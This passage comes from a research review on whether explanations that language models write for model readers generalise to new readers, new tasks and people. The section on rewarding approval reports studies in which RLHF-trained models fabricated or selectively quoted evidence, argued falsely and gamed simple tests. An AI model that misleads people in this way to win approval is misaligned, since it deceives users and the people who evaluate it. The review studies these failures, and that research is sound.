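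Li and Bowling expected a group of listeners with different amounts of experience to work even better, but replacing listeners one at a time gave a score of 0.57 in a group of two and about 0.56 in a group of ten. With one listener, each replacement cut the success rate to 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. In a group of ten, the rate fell only to about 82% because the other nine still understood the old code, so there was little pressure on the speaker to change the code. When all ten were replaced at once, the score was 0.59 again.

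Whether a code is orderly and whether it works in new cases are separate questions. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), which compares neural networks with human participants, notes that the networks can communicate well about new objects even without a structured code. If that is also true of language models, text that looks clear and systematic would still need to be tested with new readers.

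### Models that already share a language

These results apply only partly to language models. The networks began with no language and both sides were learning, so any code could work if both partners adopted it. A language model begins with a human language that its readers share. The transfer reward, the teacher's reward and tandem training also use fixed readers, which is a stricter version of Michel and colleagues' remedy. A fall from 97% to 5% is therefore very unlikely in language models.

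The writer can still adapt to a fixed reader. In West and colleagues' tandem experiment, the writer switched to German when the reader's prompt was in German. This suited the training reader but would make the text useless to someone who reads only English. More often, the mismatch would probably be subtle, such as unfamiliar notation or an omitted step that only the training reader can supply.

Some evidence suggests such differences are modest in ordinary text. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced a small reader with one that was much better at maths and came from another family, the ranking of the twelve writers hardly changed. But those writers had not been trained with either reader, and training on one reader's reward may bring out differences that rarely matter otherwise.

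The older experiments also suggest how to choose a pool of readers. Ten similar models may be little better than one. And if the reward is the average over ten readers, a text that fails completely for one of them can still get 90% of the maximum, much as Li and Bowling's speaker could ignore a single newcomer and lose little. Developers could reward the writer only when every reader succeeds, but that reward would be noisy. If five readers each succeed 80% of the time and their failures are independent, all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Switching the whole training run to a reader from another model family every few hundred steps would be closer to Li and Bowling's replacements and would take no more compute than using one reader. But the writer might forget what earlier readers needed, so researchers would have to retest those readers too.

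### From one subject to another

A writer can fit its text to the training tasks as well as to the reader. Chaabouni and colleagues tested single writer-reader pairs trained on ImageNet photographs on faces, without further training. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. Two of the pairs differed by only 0.23 points on ImageNet, but one scored 27.9% on faces and the other 68.5%.

Most studies of language models on new tasks measure only the writer's answers. Lee and colleagues trained their writer on MATH and tested it on several other problem sets. On GSM8K, single-answer accuracy was 89.1% before training, 89.4% after RLVR and 92.0% with the transfer reward. On GPQA's science questions, the figures were 32.4%, 33.0% and 34.8%. Based on the GPQA result, they describe the transfer reward as largely domain-agnostic.

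GSM8K is a weak test of that claim because school arithmetic is close to the training problems. GPQA covers a different subject, but the lead over RLVR there is about eight questions out of 448. The results suggest that the writer became slightly better at answering science questions. They don't show whether it explained them any better, because Lee and colleagues didn't give its unfinished GPQA solutions to any reader.

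Cetin and colleagues tested explanations on countdown, a task the teacher had never trained on. The aim is to reach a target by combining three or four numbers. For example, if the target is 96 and the numbers are 3, 7 and 25, a solution is 3 × (7 + 25). The teacher received 16,000 of these puzzles with their solutions and wrote an explanation for each. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7B student on the explanations and tested it on 1,000 new puzzles.

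This student did better than a model trained directly on countdown with an outcome reward, which solved 50.8%. Students that had learned only from the original maths and coding explanations solved about 49%, so the outcome reward added very little. Cetin and colleagues argue that the skill of explaining a known solution depends much less on the task than the skill of finding one. Their result is the best evidence so far that training can teach a model to explain usefully in a way that carries over to a new task.

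It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the teacher's training, though. The student saw 16,000 worked solutions along with the explanations, while the model trained with an outcome reward had to find solutions for itself. A fair test needs one student that learns from the solutions alone and another that learns from explanations the teacher wrote before its reinforcement learning. The study also used a new task but not a new kind of reader, because the student was again a Qwen model.

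Larger studies of whether reinforcement learning carries over to new subjects do not test explanations. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 released models with their predecessors from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Only six of the 18 models improved outside their training subjects, and results varied widely. A 7B coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14B version gained about 25 in coding and 24 elsewhere.

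Hu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with a 1.5B reasoning model. Training it on 40,000 maths problems raised its maths accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered its average in other subjects by 1.8. The improvement carried over to coding but not to questions that depend on knowledge of law, medicine or finance. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects grew as training continued, then levelled off. A Llama model improved in both areas, gaining 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 in other subjects.

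Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a more favourable pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on maths problems with an outcome reward. They fine-tuned another on a 32B model's reasoning for the same problems, keeping only solutions with correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | Fine-tuned on another model's reasoning |
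|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The starting models may explain much of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Qwen3-14B-Base had no post-training, so reinforcement learning may partly have taught it to answer questions in the expected form, which helps in every subject. Its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which is hard to attribute to better mathematics. Hu and colleagues' 1.5B model had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's text, so it had less to gain in this general way.

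The last column is relevant to explanations because it shows what a student gained and lost by learning from another model's text. The student became much better at maths but worse at coding and following instructions. Judging those chains of thought only by the student's maths scores would have missed the harm. The harm may come more from fine-tuning itself than from the text, but rewarding a teacher for maths results alone would not discourage it.

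The outcome-reward results are harder to apply to explanations, because a writer might solve more science problems without explaining them any better, or explain familiar facts more clearly without answering more questions correctly. Hu and colleagues' results make it plausible that habits of clear explanation learned in maths would carry over more readily to coding than to law, but this is a guess until someone tests the explanations on readers.

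### Testing new readers and new tasks together

One experiment could measure generalisation to both new readers and new tasks. Researchers would start from one model and train several writers on the same maths problems. One writer would get an outcome reward, another a transfer reward from a single reader, and a third a transfer reward from readers of several families. For testing, the researchers would hold out at least two other reader families, each with weak and strong models. They would also hold out one task close to maths, such as coding, and a more distant one, such as medical calculations. The questions should have open-ended answers.

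The researchers would give each reader the start of a writer's solution, cut off before the answer appears, and score the reader only on questions that every writer had answered correctly. They would also measure each reader's accuracy with no text and with its own reasoning, and analyse the starts of wrong solutions separately.

Suppose the transfer reward from a single reader produced these results, in percentage points above the writer with an outcome reward.

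| | Maths | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Training reader | +8 | +5 |
| New readers | +6 | +1 |

In maths, new readers get most of the benefit that the training reader gets from the explanations. In medicine, the training reader still benefits, but new readers gain almost nothing. The writer may have learned to name formulas without writing them out. The training reader knows both the mathematical and the medical formulas, while the new readers know only the mathematical ones. Changing only the reader or only the task would not reveal this failure.

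The researchers should repeat the experiment with a different family supplying the reward each time, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad partner. They should also test the writers at regular intervals to catch late declines like those in Michel and colleagues' ring and Lee and colleagues' ordinary RLVR run.

Small samples would make the results too noisy to be useful. If two accuracies are both near 50% and each comes from 100 separate questions, the standard error of their difference is about 7 points, which is larger than most of the effects in the table. With 4,000 questions each, it falls to about 1 point, and using the same questions for every writer would reduce it further. More questions can't make up for too few readers, though. If every held-out reader comes from one family, even a precise result may apply only to that family.

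## Whether explanations that work for models work for people

People differ from any language model far more than a Llama model differs from a Qwen model, so they are the hardest test of whether an explanation works for new readers. But people are too slow and expensive to read every sample in a training run, so developers would like to use models instead. That makes sense only if text that helps models also helps people.

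Whether it does depends on what people are supposed to get from the text. Studies of human readers measure four outcomes:

- whether people like the text
- whether they feel that they have understood it
- whether they judge correctly if its conclusion is right
- whether they can solve a new problem after reading it

An explanation can succeed on some of these and fail on others. Suppose a nursing student reads that mean arterial pressure is the midpoint of the two blood-pressure figures. The text is short and clear, so the student likes it and feels sure they understand it. But the formula is wrong, so the student will accept a wrong answer for one patient and calculate a wrong answer for the next.

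Some studies measure several outcomes separately. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), each participant reads one explanation of a verdict on a social situation. The explanation may contain a planted omission, contradiction or invention. The participant then says whether the reasoning has an error, whether the verdict is right, and whether they would rely on the model.

When a model acts as the reader, it has to answer a question or check a solution, which tests the last two outcomes. Many studies of people reading chains of thought collect only ratings, which measure the first two. Comparing the two kinds of study can therefore make models and people look more alike, or more different, than they are.

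### Fifteen researchers rate medical calculations

Pal and colleagues had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate chains of thought for 10 of the MedCalc-Bench problems. For each problem, OSS and DAPO each wrote one chain, and two groups of models each wrote another, sentence by sentence. In one group, QwQ and DAPO proposed sentences and OSS chose among them. In the other, QwQ and OSS proposed sentences and DAPO chose. Each participant saw five problems and scored the text from 1 to 5 for clarity, ease of following and confidence that they had understood it. They also ranked the four chains from most to least understandable.

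Participants preferred DAPO's text and the joint text by QwQ and DAPO. These scored 1.16 and 1.58 points higher on clarity than OSS's text, while the joint text by QwQ and OSS scored only 0.31 points higher. Ratings rose with the models' consistency and, less clearly, with their accuracy. Pal and colleagues infer on their project page that people also find an explanation clearer and more persuasive if it makes several models agree on an answer. They are more careful in the paper, where they warn that the comparison covers only four combinations of models.

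Four methods are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if consistency and ratings were unrelated, the two would give four methods the same ranking in one of every 24 studies, on average. Accuracy could hardly have predicted the ratings either, because readers' average accuracy on the benchmark in the swapping experiments was between 38% and 40% with all four kinds of text.

The four methods aren't really independent either. DAPO supplied sentences for both texts that participants preferred, and OSS did so for the other two. Participants may simply have preferred DAPO's style. OSS ran at the lowest of its three reasoning settings, which may have made its text terse.

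The significance tests also look stronger than they should. Fifteen people each rated five problems, which gives 75 ratings per method on each question, but the tests compare 375 pairs. Pairing each person's five ratings of one method with all five of their ratings of another would give 375 pairs, but it would count every rating five times.

The largest limitation is that nobody had to use the explanations. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that many participants lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations. These participants could say whether a text read clearly but couldn't easily tell whether it used the right formula. The study is therefore weak evidence that text on which models agree also appeals to people, and no evidence that people can do more with it.

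### Steps that feel easier to check

A more readable layout can improve people's opinion of an explanation without helping them find its mistakes. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B to write each solution as a series of self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, and readers could click on it to see which earlier steps it used. Of the 80 people in the final sample, 37 saw this format and 43 saw an ordinary chain of thought. Each person checked four school arithmetic solutions, two of them wrong, and could send corrections to the model.

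| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly (%) | 62 | 68 |
| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, but Schröppel used one-sided tests, and the usefulness result would probably miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The difference in correct judgements was not significant, and it favoured the ordinary format. Guessing would have scored 50%, so neither group did well on problems that need only basic arithmetic.

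The last row comes from a note about sample sizes, and Schröppel did not test it. Of the people with structured steps, 35% correctly recognised a mistake in any of the original solutions, compared with 56% of the others. Chance could explain the gap in a sample this small. But a tidy layout might also make a wrong solution look more trustworthy, and ratings of ease and usefulness would not reveal this problem to anyone training a model on them.

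Schröppel suggests that length cancelled out the benefits of the structure. The self-contained steps lengthened the model's output from 345 tokens to roughly 1,090. That total includes the tags that the interface needs, but the reasoning was also wordier because each step repeated its context.

### Good training text that people dislike

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model learn with what people find readable. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on several kinds of reasoning for the same set of questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. The reasoning included DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those chains, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of R1's answers, and short correct derivations that a program produced by picking out the relevant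 facts.

Training on R1's chains of thought gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. The program's derivations were among the worst training texts. People's ratings were almost the reverse. One hundred participants, 25 for each kind of text, read five examples each. They rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, giving R1's text 3.46 out of 5 and the program's derivations 4.84. They also rated R1's text as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the derivations.

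Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve models and should produce separate explanations for people. The ratings partly support this, since people found R1's working tiring to read and preferred a summary. But the experiment compares two uses of a text as well as two kinds of reader. The models trained on thousands of examples and then answered new questions without any explanation, while the people read five examples and rated them. R1's false starts and repeated checks could teach a model useful habits over thousands of examples and still hinder a model or person trying to understand one answer.

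A fairer comparison would have people and models read the same explanation, with its answer removed, and then answer the question. We can't tell from the ratings whether people would do well with R1's text despite disliking it or give up halfway.

### Which step led to which

People also read chains of thought to find out how a model arrived at its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested one part of this, whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The study used 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems.

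To find the real dependencies between sentences, the researchers deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They removed randomness from the model's sampling so that only the deletion could cause a change. They then showed people the text with four earlier sentences marked and asked which one the later sentence depended on. Exactly one was correct. As a hint, people also saw how the later sentence would begin if the correct one were missing.

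Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 such questions. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Having a technical background, having experience with AI and taking longer over a question made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

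In one of the printed questions, a model works out how far a man runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The task is to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model starts to write something else. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it changes nothing because the problem also gives the length.

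A person could therefore follow every line of the arithmetic, find any mistake in it, and still fail this test. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't tell from a model's text what caused the model to write it, which matters to an engineer who wants to know why the model did something. This is much weaker evidence that people misunderstand the argument. On a question about percentages, where the later sentence completed a calculation that an earlier one had announced, the most common choice was correct. Readers chose correctly 37.8% of the time for R1's text and 20.9% for Qwen's. The second figure is below chance, so readers' intuitions about Qwen's text were misleading.

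Models also have difficulty picking out the important steps in a solution. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures a step's importance by how much it changes the probability that the model will reach its original answer, estimated by restarting the model 50 times from just before and just after the step. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences each suggest that an earlier step may contain an error. One left the probability unchanged, while the other led the model to a misplaced point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Fine-tuning helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

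Some of the missing information is apparently not in the text in a form that either people or models can use, so replacing one kind of reader with the other would not solve the problem.

### What people can do afterwards

A study of learning has to compare people who read an explanation with people who practised without one, since practice alone improves performance. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of a machine's explanation as

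$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

where $\tau_{ex}$ is the average score on new problems of people who studied the explanation and $\tau_h$ is the average score of people who learned from examples alone. The title is an older term for a system whose explanations make this difference positive.

Their participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates one fault from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide. They then tested whether people could use the strategy to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

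A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Several language models turned the rules into plain English, and other models scored the results. The researchers then checked the highest-scoring explanations for errors and chose among them. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanation, 62 read the generated explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts.

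The three groups did not differ significantly in any of the three settings. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size, but there was no sign of a large one. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, those with expert explanations beat those without any by about one standard deviation on circuits, while the generated explanations still gave no advantage. This analysis was exploratory and split those 56 people among three groups, so a new study needs to confirm the benefit of expert writing.

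The model judges' scores had given no indication of this. For two other tasks, the judges scored the generated explanations well above hand-made templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. Ai and colleagues think that the judges failed to penalise complexity. The generated explanations were longer and more elaborate than the experts' texts, which were brief and concentrated on the rule for choosing a test. However, the judges were only asked for opinions and did not have to use the explanations. Having a model solve circuits after reading each explanation might have predicted people's results better, though a long explanation would probably have hindered the model less than it hindered people.

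People can also learn from a model without reading its explanations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing against itself. Four leading grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrated those concepts. This is close to what Pal and colleagues hope explanations will make possible, but AlphaZero doesn't write chains of thought, and the players learned from selected positions. They were also among the best-prepared students in the world. There were only four of them, and practice may account for part of their improvement. The result suggests that a well-chosen example can sometimes convey an idea that nobody has yet put into words. Rewards for written explanations leave out that possibility.

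The most encouraging evidence from people for using a model as the reader still comes from Kirchner and colleagues' game, where training against a small verifier kept solutions about as easy for people to check as they had been at the start. The verifier and the people at least had the same task, which was to judge whether a solution was correct.

### Rewarding approval directly

Developers could reward explanations that people approve of, instead of using a model as the reader. But a writer can win people's approval by being convincing, even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened in an apparently standard training set-up.

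One 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers, and another learned to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For the question answering, they came from two reward models trained on people's evaluations, one on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

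People then checked the outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The table shows results as percentages and changes in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
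|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people ended up judging answers less accurately than chance. Their approval rate rose by only 6 points, although their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24, so they probably also rejected more of the right ones. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence and made consistent but false arguments. The programs became harder to read, and passed the tests that people thought of while failing others.

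Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from rewarding approval. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut off the stories after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged between 86% and 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Because the writer couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward couldn't favour correct answers, training could only improve how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

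Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model that wrote out its reasoning, and full stories for both the writer and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Most of the gain came from access to the full stories, since accuracy stayed near chance when they cut the stories again but kept the other changes.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. After the corrected training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those were. The original human results still show that people with the passage in front of them can become worse at judging a model whose training favoured plausible arguments. The correction changes the explanation of why the model learned to argue that way. Rewarding approval is most dangerous when the writer can't get the answer right or the evaluator can't see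 the evidence. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that learned from users' feedback.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. A reader could therefore be satisfied with a response that left them less informed.

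Approval is also unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences between unfamiliar texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu then corrupted the labels that reward models learn from. The useful signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the models' accuracy on the standard test hardly changed, so developers might not notice the loss.

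Inconsistent raters can change the outcome as well as add noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgements about values, where people may have no settled opinion. Ratings of an explanation's clarity might be more consistent, but a person who has just read an unfamiliar proof may not have a settled opinion about its clarity either.

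Developers could instead base the reward on what people do after reading, such as whether they spot a planted mistake or solve a related problem. Persuasive writing alone would not raise that score. Testing people this way would take far more of their time than asking for a rating, so it is probably more practical as an occasional check on a model reader than as the reward for every sample.

### Knowledge, memory, length and bias

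A writer can safely leave out what its reader already knows, but models and people know different things. A small model may have memorised hundreds of medical formulas and still make mistakes in multiplication, while a nurse with a calculator can multiply reliably but may not remember the formulas. A weaker model is therefore not necessarily a more humanlike reader, and asking a stronger model to imagine a person may not work either. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reports on a study in which more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, estimated how difficult exam questions would be for people. The models mostly couldn't tell what made the questions hard. If a model reader can follow steps that people find hard, its success gives the writer no reason to explain them.

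Models and people also differ in memory. A model can refer directly to any earlier part of a text that fits in its context window, but a person who read three pages ago that $k$ is the number of patients has to remember it or go back and look. Schröppel draws on cognitive load theory, which separates the effort a problem itself requires from the effort added by poor presentation. A transfer reward penalizes added effort only where it also affects a model, so it may not penalize a writer for scattering definitions over a long chain of thought.

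Repeating the context in each step helps with memory but makes the text longer, which is more of a problem for people than for models. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer chains of thought usually helped weak models more. The evidence on people suggests the opposite. Kirchner and colleagues' participants struggled with long solutions under a 45-second limit, Bhambri and colleagues' participants found R1's text exhausting, and the only hint of a benefit in Ai and colleagues' study came from the shortest explanations. None of these studies varied length alone, so the right length for a person is unknown. A developer who wants text for people could still limit the model reader to what a person would read in the time available, and reward the writer based on how well its text works within that limit.

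Biases are harder to deal with because models and people share some of them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing a chain of thought could mislead a model judging an answer. The pattern was similar for the model's own answers and another model's. Wu also tested 15 language models as judges of text. The models detected nearly all swapped preferences when their earlier reasoning was visible, but missed more than half when Wu removed it. Almost all of the models gave in to explicit social pressure.

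If confident, detailed reasoning persuades both models and people, training against a model reader could produce text that deceives people, and a panel of other models might rate that text highly. Pal and colleagues give a related warning that models may agree on an explanation only because they share a bias. If people have a weakness that models lack, such as losing track of a long argument, the model reader will never penalise text that exploits it. Developers can find both kinds of failure only by giving people some of the text, with wrong explanations mixed in, and recording how many mistakes they catch.
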